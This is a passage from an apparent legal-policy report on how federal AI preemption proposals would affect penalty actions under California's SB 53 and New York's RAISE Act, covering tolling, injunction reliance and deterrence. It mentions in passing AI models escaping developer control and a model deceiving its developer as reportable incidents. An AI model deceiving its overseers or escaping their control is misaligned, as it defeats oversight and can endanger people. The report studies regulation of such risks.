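A differently worded federal bill could settle the point. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), introduced that September, describes its purpose as a temporary moratorium "preempting certain State laws". A developer could connect section 5(e) to that phrase much more easily than to the word "enforce".

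The clause would also affect SB 53's whistleblower protections. If the act's requirements were suspended, an employee who reported a missing framework might not be reporting a violation. The protection for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk does not depend on a violation, so it would be more likely to survive, unless the court suspended the whole act.

### New York without the clause

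The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE amendment contains no equivalent of section 5(e). If a court found that the federal ban blocked only lawsuits, a developer would have no further reason under New York law to think its duties had lapsed. The same federal statute could therefore have different effects in the two states.

| How courts read the ban and section 5(e) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
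| The ban blocks only enforcement, and section 5(e) goes no further | Duties continue, no penalty suits | Duties continue, no penalty suits |
| The ban blocks only enforcement, but section 5(e) suspends the act | No duties during the ban | Duties continue, no penalty suits |
| The ban gives developers a right not to be subject to state AI laws | No duties during the ban | No duties during the ban |

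Suppose section 5(e) suspended SB 53 and a developer then lost control of a model, causing a death. The developer would not have to tell California but would still have to notify New York's office within 72 hours. If it failed to do so, New York could not penalize it while the ban lasted.

The split would matter more for confidential documents than for published ones. Californians could still read a framework or transparency report posted online for New York, but companies send confidential documents, such as the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, to each state separately.

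### What a compliance officer would have to do

If the ban suspended only the remedy, ignoring SB 53 would still be illegal, and a compliance officer would have to tell the company so. Many business contracts require a supplier to comply with applicable law, so a customer might claim that the developer had broken its contract by breaking SB 53. Developers would also still have to keep any information they redact from published documents for five years, as both acts require. That period is shorter than the ban, so a company that redacted a report in 2027 could lawfully discard the redacted material in 2032, three years before the state could sue again.

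If the duty were suspended, the company could stop publishing and reporting without breaking either law. But leaving its old framework online while abandoning the safeguards in it might deceive the public, and the state could probably sue over that under a general law. The officer would therefore need to withdraw or correct the document before the company changed its practices.

If the laws were void, the officer could close the compliance program without planning for them to become enforceable again, because any future duty would come from a new statute. But if the laws turned out to be still valid, a company that did this would have spent years breaking them.

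A compliance officer would probably have to decide whether to keep complying before any court had ruled. It would be safest to assume that the duties continued, at least for New York. A cheaper option would be to keep filing incident reports and preserving test results, which would be hard to reconstruct years later, and to spend less on the parts of the transparency reports that the company could write afterwards.

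### What a legislature could do

Both legislatures could amend their laws during the ban, because the House text did not restrict lawmaking. California would have reason to, since SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations might be badly out of date by 2035. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer.

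The effect of an amendment would depend on the status of the original law. If only the remedy were suspended, a new threshold would bind developers as soon as it took effect. If the duty were suspended, the amendment would not bind them until the ban ended, as with the insolvency law in *Lewis*. If the original law were void, the legislature would have nothing to amend and would have to pass a complete replacement.

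California could also settle the dispute over section 5(e) by amending the act to say that a federal law that only restricts enforcement does not suspend the act's duties. Developers could then not use California's own wording to escape those duties. The amendment would not help if Congress had given developers a federal right to ignore the duties, because a state cannot take that right away.

Either legislature could accidentally repeal its own law by passing a new AI safety law during the ban. Wisconsin's old abortion ban stayed on the books after *Roe*, but the detailed abortion laws that the state passed later repealed it. A legislature could avoid that result by stating in the new law that the old duties remain in place.

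## Whether penalties could be claimed after the ban ends

On the day the House passed the moratorium, DLA Piper's client note *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) called it unclear whether companies could be liable only for what they did after the ten years, or whether states could then investigate breaches from the years of the ban. The moratorium's wording favours the states. But an attorney general would still have to sue before the state's own deadline, which in California is probably only one year.

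### What the ten-year period limits

In AGORA's copy of the bill, the words "during the 10-year period" limit when a state may enforce its law, not which conduct the law covers. If a developer concealed a fatal loss of control in the third year and California sued in the eleventh, California would be enforcing its law after the period had ended. The House could have barred states from ever penalising what a company did during the ten years.

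The bill also has no clause cancelling liability that builds up during the ban. In other laws, Congress has been much more explicit about existing claims. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which blocks many lawsuits against gun makers, required courts to dismiss pending cases immediately.

A developer would respond by invoking the immunity that a court might read into the ban in order to uphold it. If that immunity suspended the duty, there would be no breach for the state to penalize later. SB 53's preemption clause could have the same result, but only in California. Even if the duty continued, the developer could argue that the immunity permanently covered its conduct during the ban, because a ten-year pause would be worth little if the company then owed penalties for all ten years.

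### Penalties for conduct during an injunction

The US Supreme Court faced a similar question about court orders in 1982 and left it open. Illinois required companies making certain takeover offers to register them with the state. MITE Corp. wanted to buy Chicago Rivet & Machine Co. without registering. On 2 February 1979 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred the Illinois Secretary of State from enforcing the law against MITE while the case was pending. MITE published its offer three days later. The judge soon held the law unconstitutional and made the injunction permanent, and MITE eventually abandoned the bid.

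In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Illinois Secretary of State said he would seek civil and criminal penalties for MITE's unregistered offer if he won on appeal. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held the Illinois law invalid, which ruled out penalties, so it did not decide whether the injunction would have protected MITE if the law had been valid. Two justices wrote separately on that question and disagreed with each other.

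Justice Stevens thought the injunction gave no lasting protection. In his view, it stopped the Secretary of State from "invoking, applying, or enforcing" the law only while the order was in force. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction because the challenger will probably win, and usually makes the challenger post a bond in case it loses. Stevens thought this was hard to reconcile with permanent immunity from penalties. He also thought federal judges had no power to excuse anyone from a valid state law.

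Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, would have presumed that the protection was permanent unless the order said otherwise. He reasoned that a company planning an expensive takeover would take "little solace from temporary immunity" if the state could penalise it later, and MITE had stated in a federal filing that it would not go ahead without an injunction. Marshall also thought his rule would burden the state little, because Illinois could still penalise MITE for anything it did before or after the injunction, and other companies for conduct at any time.

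The disagreement matters here because the order the justices were interpreting temporarily barred "enforcing" a state law, as the House moratorium would have done by statute. On Stevens's reading, the state could collect penalties once the ban ended, while on Marshall's the developer would still be protected.

Stevens's objection about power does not apply to Congress, which can override state law. He wrote in a footnote that a conflicting federal rule nullifies a state law whether or not anyone ever sues. *The Partial Birth Abortion Ban Act, Part Two* (Amar 2003), a law professor's column, suggested that Congress could probably authorise federal courts to grant this kind of immunity, and that it could make reliance on an injunction a complete defence to federal crimes. The question about an enforcement ban would therefore be whether Congress had granted lasting immunity, and the House text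 did not mention any.

Marshall's presumption is hard to apply to a ban. He justified it partly on the ground that a challenger seeking an injunction must prove that the state law is in serious doubt and that enforcement would cause irreparable harm. A developer would not have to prove either to benefit from a ban, and SB 53 might be valid. The developer could reply that a federal statute is safer to rely on than a judge's preliminary order. That is true, but only for what the statute covers, and this one's prohibition used only the word "enforce".

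The injunction cases would apply directly if a developer sued first. A federal judge might uphold the ban and bar California from bringing a penalty action, and the developer might then stop publishing transparency reports. If a higher court later held the ban unconstitutional, California's law would be valid and the injunction would be lifted, but the developer would have relied on the injunction when it stopped publishing. Stevens and Marshall disagreed about this situation.

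### How other courts have treated reliance

The Supreme Court has not returned to the question, and the few decisions from other courts conflict. *Goshen County Co-op. Beet Ass'n v. Pearson* (1985) involved 34 sugar-beet growers who had agreed to sell only through their association. In May 1983 a federal injunction freed them to deal directly with a sugar company. An appeals court suspended the injunction three weeks later and eventually reversed it. By then the growers had signed contracts and planted their crops, and the association sued them for breaking their agreement. Justice Rose, writing for the Wyoming Supreme Court, found Stevens's opinion persuasive and held that the injunction had not shielded them.

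Rose also described two older cases. In Illinois, a company paid vehicle charges at the old rate while an injunction blocked an increase, and had to pay the difference after the state won on appeal. Indiana's supreme court upheld most of a sales and use tax law that a trial judge had blocked, but applied its ruling only to the future. Shoppers and merchants would otherwise have faced fines and imprisonment for not paying or collecting the tax while the injunction was in force.

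The Illinois company had to pay ordinary vehicle charges, and the Wyoming growers lost their defense to a claim for contract damages. The Indiana court was concerned about punishment. A penalty action under SB 53 is closer to the Indiana case because its purpose is to punish. A judge might therefore be more reluctant to allow it than the Wyoming decision suggests.

In a law-review article, *The Enduring Protection of Prospective Relief*, Yeomans (2023) found some support for that reluctance in *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920). Oklahoma had capped a laundry company's prices and could fine it $500 for each day it charged more. The Supreme Court told the trial judge to block the fines that built up during the lawsuit, even if the price caps turned out to be lawful, as long as the company had reasonable grounds for challenging them. The Court did not explain what gave a judge the power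 to do this.

Yeomans argues that federal courts must have this power. People often sue because they are afraid to exercise a right that a state threatens to punish, and an injunction would not relieve that fear if the state could punish them later. She also notes that after the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that public-sector unions could not charge fees to non-members, the federal appeals courts unanimously refused to make unions liable for fees they had collected under the old rule. These are good reasons to protect someone who relied on what a court had said, but they apply less strongly to a developer that relied on its own reading of an ambiguous statute.

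### Fair notice

A developer could also argue that penalties claimed after the ban ends would violate due process, which requires a state to give people fair notice of what it forbids before punishing them. When the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that due process and the constitutional ban on retroactive criminal laws prevented states from punishing people for abortions that took place before the decision.

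The fair-notice argument would be weaker if the enforcement ban suspended only the remedy, because the duties would have stayed in the state code throughout and the federal statute would have mentioned only enforcement. Amar points out that the Supreme Court might treat a statute's warning as sufficient notice even while a lower court is blocking the statute. Mitchell, the former Texas solicitor general who argues that courts cannot erase statutes, takes the same position.

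A developer would have a much better defence if a state official or a court had told it that it didn't have to comply. Marshall cited a case in which the Supreme Court overturned a picketer's conviction because a police officer had allowed the protest. If California's attorney general announced in the second year of a ban that SB 53's duties were suspended, a later attorney general would have trouble penalising companies that believed the announcement.

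A judge could also treat a company's reliance as a reason to reduce the penalty rather than waive it. Because the penalty depends on how severe the violation was, a court might award $50,000 against a company that followed plausible legal advice and the full $1 million against one that used the ban to conceal a death.

State legislatures could try to settle the matter in advance. Yeomans describes a clause in SB 8, the Texas abortion law, that bars defendants from relying on a court decision that was later overruled, even if it was still in force when they acted. California or New York could similarly declare that companies remain liable for breaches committed during a federal ban. A developer would then have little basis for claiming it lacked notice. But the declaration would have no effect if federal law had suspended the duty itself.

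### Conduct before the ban

The state's claim would be strongest for breaches that took place before the ban began, because the duty was then in force and the developer had no federal protection. Even Marshall accepted that a state could punish what a company did before it obtained an injunction.

The developer's best precedent is probably *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill* (1964). States had convicted protesters of trespass for sit-ins at segregated lunch counters. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gave people a right to be served regardless of race. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the new law ended prosecutions for earlier sit-ins that were still under appeal. A developer could argue that a federal right to be free of state AI laws should cancel old penalties in the same way.

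The comparison is weak for a temporary ban on enforcement. In 1964 Congress permanently entitled people to do what the protesters did. The House moratorium would not have entitled anyone to hide a safety incident, and states could have resumed enforcement in 2035.

### Conduct during the ban

If the duty continued during the ban, the state has a reasonable argument from the text that it can penalise breaches from those years once the ban ends, though a court could still prefer Marshall's view.

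Breaches that continue after the ban ends would be easier to penalise. If a developer had never published a frontier AI framework, the attorney general could sue over that failure from the first day the state could enforce its law, without relying on conduct during the ban. Marshall drew a similar distinction when he would have barred Illinois from penalising an offer made under the injunction but let the state undo a completed takeover, because its effects continued. A company's failure to run a safety test before releasing a model in 2028 would be harder to treat as a continuing breach, especially if the company has since withdrawn the model.

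### Suits already pending when the ban starts

The House text made no exception for suits that a state had already filed. An attorney general who asks a court for a trial date or a judgment is still enforcing the law, so the ban would stop a pending penalty action. It would also stop the state from collecting a penalty that a court had ordered but the company had not paid.

The court could pause the case or dismiss it. A pause would be much better for the state, because the original filing date would still count. California normally requires a plaintiff to bring a case to trial within five years of filing it, but time during which a court has stayed the case doesn't count. If the court dismissed the case, the attorney general would have to file again after the ban, and the company could object that the filing deadline had passed.

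### Deadlines and tolling

A statute of limitations sets the deadline for bringing a lawsuit, and the period usually starts on the date of the violation. Neither SB 53's penalty section nor the RAISE Act's appears to set its own deadline, so the general rules probably apply.

California's time limits for filing suit vary by type of claim. Justia's *2009 California Code of Civil Procedure* (2009) lists two years for a suit over an assault and five for some disputes about land, for example. Section 340(b) of the same code gives the state one year to sue for a penalty under a statute. Section 214(2) of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR) allows three years for a suit to recover a penalty created by statute.

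California and New York both pause the deadline for filing a suit while a statute prevents the plaintiff from suing, which lawyers call tolling. Section 356 of California's Code of Civil Procedure excludes any time during which an "injunction or statutory prohibition" blocks the suit (FindLaw, *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*, 2025). New York's CPLR 204(a) is worded almost identically.

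The California Supreme Court has already applied section 356 to a federal prohibition, which counts against any argument by a developer that these rules refer only to prohibitions in state law. *Estate of Caravas* (1952), a unanimous decision written by Justice Traynor, concerned a man who died in San Francisco in 1941. His only heir was his mother, in German-occupied Greece. The Trading With the Enemy Act prevented her from claiming his estate in a California court, and she died in 1944. Her estate filed a claim in 1947, after the normal five-year deadline. The court held that the federal act was a statutory prohibition and that the time it had blocked the claim did not count toward the deadline.

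California's attorney general had opposed the claim, arguing that this deadline extinguished the right itself and so could not be extended. The court rejected the distinction. Traynor reasoned that deadlines exist because people with good claims normally sue promptly, and that this assumption fails when the law prevents them from suing. An attorney general who had waited out a federal ban could cite the decision to argue for extending the deadline.

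New York's highest court reached a similar result in *Lubonty v. U.S. Bank* (2019). Federal bankruptcy law had automatically blocked a bank from suing a homeowner who had filed for bankruptcy, and the court held that CPLR 204(a) paused the statute of limitations while the bank was blocked.

A developer could still argue that extending a state deadline defeats the purpose of the federal ban. The House text gives this argument little support, since it did not mention deadlines and allowed states to enforce their laws again after ten years.

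### A worked example

Suppose Congress bans enforcement from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030, and a large frontier developer violates both state laws on 1 January 2028. The example assumes that the duties continue during the ban and that the limitations period starts on the day of the violation.

Without tolling, California's one-year period ends on 1 January 2029, 18 months before the ban ends, so the claim expires before the state can sue. New York's three-year period ends on 1 January 2031, which gives its attorney general six months after the ban to file.

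With tolling, none of the time before 1 July 2030 counts. California has a full year from then, until about 1 July 2031, and New York has until about 1 July 2033.

If the ban instead lasted ten years, until 30 June 2037, both claims would expire before it ended unless the limitation periods were tolled. With tolling, California could sue until mid-2038 and New York until mid-2040, more than twelve years after the violation.

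A breach shortly before the ban can be harder to penalise than one during it. If the developer broke the laws on 1 March 2027, New York's limitation period would end on 1 March 2030 without tolling, four months before the three-year ban ended. With tolling, the four months before the ban would still count, so the state would have four months less to bring a claim afterwards.

| Violation and length of ban | California, no tolling | California, with tolling | New York, no tolling | New York, with tolling |
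|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027, three-year ban | Expires during ban | 1 March 2031 | Expires during ban | 1 March 2033 |
| 1 January 2028, three-year ban | Expires during ban | 1 July 2031 | 1 January 2031 | 1 July 2033 |
| 1 January 2028, ten-year ban | Expires during ban | 1 July 2038 | Expires during ban | 1 July 2040 |

The limitations period could also start later, because courts sometimes count from the date the plaintiff discovers the violation. That would matter a great deal for a concealed incident. But in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the US Supreme Court refused to count from discovery in federal penalty suits, partly because investigating wrongdoing is the government's job. State courts could interpret their own deadlines differently.

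If a court refused to toll the one-year period, California could still sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which has a four-year deadline. The California Supreme Court has held that this deadline applies even when the claim is based on a violation of a statute with a shorter one. After a three-year ban, the attorney general could sue until 1 January 2032 over the violation in the example, but the maximum penalty would be $2,500 per violation rather than $1 million.

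Either legislature could remove most of this uncertainty by amending its AI law to pause the deadline for penalty claims during any federal ban. Yeomans reports that Mitchell recommends similar clauses to legislatures whose laws might face an injunction. Enacting the amendment before any deadline passed would be safest, since companies would object more strongly if a state revived an expired claim.

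### Evidence, elections and renewal

An attorney general who could still sue might be unable to prove the case, because employees would have left and the company might have deleted the model and its test records. For a report published on 1 January 2028, the five-year duty to keep redacted information would outlast a three-year ban and California's tolled deadline, but it would end six months before New York's deadline.

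Companies must also preserve evidence when they reasonably expect a lawsuit. A developer might say that it didn't expect a lawsuit while federal law forbade one. The attorney general could ask the developer in writing to keep its records during the ban, but the developer might object that a formal demand was itself enforcement.

A new attorney general would often have to decide whether to sue. California limits its attorney general to two four-year terms, so whoever held the office in July 2027 would have to leave by January 2035, more than two years before the ten-year ban in the example ended. A successor might prefer to spend the office's money on recent violations, particularly if the old ones involved models that nobody used anymore.

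Congress could also extend the ban before it expired, as it repeatedly did with the moratorium on internet taxes. Tolling would preserve the old claims through each extension, but the evidence would keep getting older, and Congress could cancel the claims in any extension bill.

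## How other wordings of a federal ban would change the result

The House moratorium barred states from enforcing their AI laws. Other federal proposals would take money away from states that enforce such laws, or bar states from having them at all. The wording can affect whether the attorney general can sue during the ban, whether the developer must still obey the state law, and whether the state can sue later over the developer's conduct during that time.

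### A condition on broadband money

In June 2025 Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on grants from a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme, to which the bill would have added $500 million. They did this because the Senate's Byrd Rule limits reconciliation bills to provisions that affect the budget.

A funding condition would normally let California choose between taking the money and enforcing SB 53. Developers would have to obey the law either way. If California took the money and sued a developer anyway, the condition would give the developer no defence, and the broken promise would be a matter between California and the US Department of Commerce.

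Arnold and Bullock concluded that the condition would most likely have applied to the whole $42.45 billion, not just the new $500 million. California's share of the original programme was about $1.9 billion and New York's was about $665 million. California's attorney general might therefore have risked the state's entire share by suing for SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

Arnold and Bullock also argued that the condition could work as a direct ban. The text provided that no "eligible entity", meaning a state in the programme, "may enforce" its AI laws, and it did not make the loss of money the only consequence. They expected courts to let a company rely on those words, either to seek a federal court ruling before the state sued or as a defence afterwards. They cited *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) as precedent, in which airlines used similar words in the Airline Deregulation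 Act to stop Texas from policing their fare advertisements. In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), they found the same problem in the five-year compromise text of 29 June, which exempted general laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

Arnold and Bullock's argument is stronger for a developer that the state has already sued than for one that sues first. The airline statute was not a funding condition, and in *Armstrong*, the Medicaid case, the Supreme Court refused to let private companies sue partly because a federal official could withhold money from the state. The Commerce Department could do the same here. That reasoning does not prevent a defendant from relying on the words "may enforce", although a court might still treat them as a promise that only the federal government can invoke. A penalty action does not normally qualify for removal to federal court, so Arnold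 and Bullock appear to be wrong that an out-of-state company could move the state's case there.

If the condition barred suits, it would be a "statutory prohibition", and California's one-year deadline for suing would stop running. If California could sue but held back to keep its funding, no statute would prohibit the suit, and the deadline would probably keep running. The state could then permanently lose penalties that it would have kept under an outright ban.

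The anti-commandeering rule is less of an obstacle to a funding condition, because a state can refuse the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. But in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it held that Congress could not threaten to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money to make the state expand the programme. Broadband grants are a tiny part of a state's budget compared with Medicaid, so a state would find it hard to show coercion. States would have a better objection if Congress attached the condition to grants they had already accepted.

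### A ban on having the laws at all

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as preempting state laws "related to AI development". The official text is narrower. Under section 121 of *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

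The words "continue in effect" resolve the question that the House moratorium left open. If a state law cannot continue in effect, it cannot impose a duty, so a developer that ignored it during those three years would not break it. Federal law on medical devices uses almost the same phrase, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that it blocked an injured patient's suit under New York law because it displaced the state's requirements themselves. The draft also uses the word "preemption" for its prohibition, which would trigger the clause in SB 53 that withdraws the act where federal law preempts it. The duty would therefore be suspended in both California and New York.

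If the ban expired after three years, the state laws would probably take effect again, as the old state insolvency laws did when Congress repealed the bankruptcy act. The attorney general could then sue over breaches from before the ban, if the deadline for suing had been paused, but not over conduct during the ban.

The word "establish" creates a problem for legislatures that the House moratorium did not. If California updated SB 53's computing threshold in the second year of the ban, a developer could argue that the state had established a forbidden law and would have to pass it again after the ban ended. In *Lewis*, California's Supreme Court held that the federal bankruptcy act only postponed a state law passed while the act was in force, but that act did not expressly forbid states to legislate. A legislature could delay an amendment's effective date until the ban ended, although passing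 the amendment might still count as establishing a law.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that the draft's most important flaw is its effect on future laws. He expects AI risks to grow and states to respond in 2027, 2028 and 2029 with laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026.

### How much of the two laws the draft would displace

*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act as laws the draft would "federalize", and California's law on training-data summaries as one it would "preempt". Section 121 has a single prohibition, so this distinction would not affect whether a state could sue.

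The draft might still leave parts of both laws in force. It protects general laws and state laws "applicable to activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. Read literally, this could save all of SB 53, since the act applies to released models as well as unreleased ones. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the ban with little to do. But it might examine the duties one at a time:

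- **Frontier AI frameworks.** These mainly govern how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it. The draft's definition of "development" covers both, so the state duty would probably be suspended.
- **Transparency reports.** A company publishes one when it releases a model, which helps the state. But the report must describe risk assessments that the company made before release, which helps the developer.
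- **Incident reports.** If a company loses control of a model that customers are already using, the duty to report it applies after deployment. California would have a good argument that it could still sue.
- **Summaries of risks from internal use.** Section 121 defines deploying a model as making it "available for use", without requiring that an outsider be the user. The draft's general definition does require a third party. California could argue that a model becomes deployed under section 121 once the company's own staff start using it.

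Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, not how the legislature labelled it. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. The ban applied to sales but worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate. On this approach, a state could not keep a training rule in force by attaching it to a model's release. A duty to report an accident would be easier to keep in force, because a company can comply without changing how it trains models.

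The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also concludes that the draft would most affect frontier laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Its effect on other laws is less certain. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace parts of Texas's and Colorado's AI laws and might reach some state laws on child safety and chatbots. He would accept a bill that replaced only the state frontier laws with federal equivalents.

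### The federal duties that would replace them

Unlike the House moratorium, the draft would impose its own duties on developers, which makes it much easier to defend as ordinary preemption. Bullock found that some of them copy SB 53 almost word for word. They cover frontier AI frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, which developers would have to send within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor every six months.

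The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the published documents. Neither state's penalty section sets a quality standard for frameworks beyond the contents the statute requires. Bullock says that xAI, for example, complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework.

The maximum federal penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A company that breached its framework for 100 days could owe $100 million. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that this may be less strict than the state laws, which do not clearly limit a continuing breach to $1 million a day. But a state court might treat the whole breach as one violation.

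The draft also differs from the state laws in what it would penalise:

- Its penalties would apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, not just those with more than $500 million. A company with $400 million in revenue that concealed a fatal loss of control could therefore face a penalty.
- A loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. This would fill the gap in SB 53 that became apparent after the Hugging Face break-in.
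- A model that deceived its developer would not, for that reason alone, trigger a report.
- The ban on misleading statements would cover only statements that a company knowingly made in a transparency report. A false press release would fall outside it.

State attorneys general could sue for the federal penalties and for court orders to comply. Trahan's office presents this as a single standard with several enforcers, so that protection does not depend on the federal government alone. But a state attorney general would first have to opt in under Commerce Department rules, and the draft sets no deadline for writing them. The state would also normally have to send its complaint to the US attorney general before filing.

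The US attorney general could then join the case or bring a separate one. A federal suit over the same violations would prevent new state suits against the same defendant and pause any already filed. California could resume its case if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. If the Justice Department settled for a small amount on terms that a court treated as binding, California's case might never resume.

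The starting dates leave another gap. If Congress enacted the draft on 1 July 2027, the state duties covered by Section 121 would stop immediately, because that section has no delayed starting date. Large developers, however, would have until 1 July 2028 to publish and follow a federal framework. A company that skipped a promised safety test on 1 January 2028 would probably breach neither the state duties nor the federal ones. Congress could avoid this by delaying the ban until the federal duties began.

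The federal duties would expire on the same day as the ban, 1 July 2030. Existing penalties would probably survive, because a general federal law preserves liability under a temporary statute unless that statute expressly cancels it. Federal penalty suits usually have a five-year deadline, so if the company skipped a test on 1 January 2029 instead, the federal government could sue until 1 January 2034, and an attorney general who had opted in probably could too. The state could not recover an SB 53 penalty for skipping that test, because the state duty was suspended that day.

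### A federal minimum

Congress could also set minimum duties and let states demand more (a "federal floor"), as it does with the minimum wage. If the statute preserved stronger state laws, attorneys general could still bring most penalty actions under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and developers would have to obey both federal and state rules.

Disputes would be about which state rules were stronger. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is clearly stricter than a federal deadline of 15 days. California's definition of an incident is broader than the draft's on deception by models but narrower on loss of control, so a court that compared the definitions as a whole might struggle to rank them. Congress could avoid this by preserving any state rule that a developer can obey without breaking the federal one.

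A company that concealed a death might then owe a federal penalty as well as penalties in both states. Congress would have to decide whether a payment under one law reduced what the company owed under another. If the federal duties later expired, the state laws would remain in force.

### Why the executive order cannot bar a penalty action

President Trump's December 2025 order targets state AI laws without a new statute. If California sued a developer for breaching SB 53, the developer could not use the order as a defence. An executive order can displace state law only if the Constitution, a federal statute or a treaty gives the president the power to do so.

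The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow an international court's ruling about Mexican citizens on death row. The Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither a treaty nor Congress had given the president's instruction the force of domestic law. The case for presidential power was stronger there than it is for AI, because the United States had an international obligation to follow the ruling.

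The order instead relied on steps by other parts of the government. It threatened states with the loss of broadband money, which puts pressure on them but leaves their attorneys general free to sue. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. An agency rule can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given the agency, and the commission's main statutes concern communications by wire and radio. The order also called for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws, which suggests that the president cannot preempt them alone.

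The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. To do so, it would need an argument that did not depend on the order. It might argue that the laws burden interstate commerce too heavily, or that compulsory reports violate developers' freedom of speech. A court that agreed could issue an injunction against penalty actions. If a higher court later upheld the state law, the attorney general would face the question of whether a company that relied on the injunction can owe penalties for what it did while the injunction was in force. Justices Stevens and Marshall disagreed on that question in *Edgar v. MITE*.

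### Congress in December 2026

The main Senate negotiations in 2026 were between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that negotiators were considering a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. The draft's effect on penalty actions would depend on whether it displaced the state duties or only their enforcement, and on whether state attorneys general could enforce the federal duty.

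McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI that month, but warned that they might not act quickly. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told them the committee could not take up a bill before the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

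The House draft has also met resistance from the House Democratic Commission on AI, which came out against it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors had published the draft for comment before introducing it as a bill. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

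Democrats won the Senate in November and will control both chambers in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the result could lead to a federal standard. President Trump can still veto bills, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. A ban on enforcement with no federal duties in return therefore looks less likely than it did in 2025, when Republicans could try to pass one through reconciliation. A compromise like the Great American AI Act, which would replace state laws with federal ones, seems more plausible.

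### The results compared

The table assumes that courts uphold each measure. The last column concerns only what a developer did while the measure was in force.

| Federal measure | Can the state bring a penalty action during it? | Does the state duty continue? | Can the state seek its own penalty afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium | No | Probably, with more doubt in California | Possibly, if the duty continued and the deadline stopped running |
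| Funding condition, with loss of money as the only sanction | Yes, but it may lose the money | Yes | Yes, but the deadline probably keeps running |
| Funding condition, as Arnold and Bullock read it | No, if the state takes part in the programme | Probably, with more doubt in California | Possibly, as under the House moratorium |
| Great American AI Act, for state rules on development | No, but it could seek federal penalties after opting in | No | No, though federal penalties may remain available |
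| Great American AI Act, for state rules on released models | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the normal deadline |
| Federal minimum that preserves stronger state laws | Yes, under the state rules it preserves | Yes, for those rules | Yes, within the normal deadline |
| December 2025 executive order alone | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the normal deadline |

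## How much the penalties deter, with and without a ban

On plausible assumptions, a ten-year enforcement ban would remove almost 90% of the financial threat of a penalty action, even if the state could sue once the ban ended. That threat is already tiny for the largest developers. They would worry more about the evidence and publicity that a lawsuit brings, and a ban would postpone those too. Companies also have reasons to keep their safety promises that do not depend on either state law.

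### The expected cost of a breach

Economists usually analyse penalties with the model in Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a company breaks a rule if G > p × F, where:

- G is what the company gains from the breach.
- p is the chance that it will have to pay a penalty.
- F is the size of the penalty.

If a company thinks it has a 50% chance of paying $1 million, the expected penalty is $500,000. It would commit a breach worth $600,000 but not one worth $400,000.

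An enforcement ban delays the penalty and makes it less certain. The expected penalty is then p × s × F ÷ (1 + r)^t, where t is the number of years the state must wait and s is the chance that its claim survives the legal objections a company could raise after the ban. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return the company could earn by investing the money in the meantime.

Suppose the breach happens at the start of a ten-year ban and the discount rate is 10%. Waiting for the ban to end reduces the expected penalty from $500,000 to about $193,000. If the claim also has only a 30% chance of surviving, the expected penalty falls to about $58,000. If the ban suspends the duty itself, the expected penalty is zero, because there is no breach to penalise.

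The table applies the same assumptions to a three-year ban and to larger cases. The $18 million case is the earlier example of five violations in both states, and the $100 million case is a framework breach that a California court counts as a separate violation on each of 100 days.

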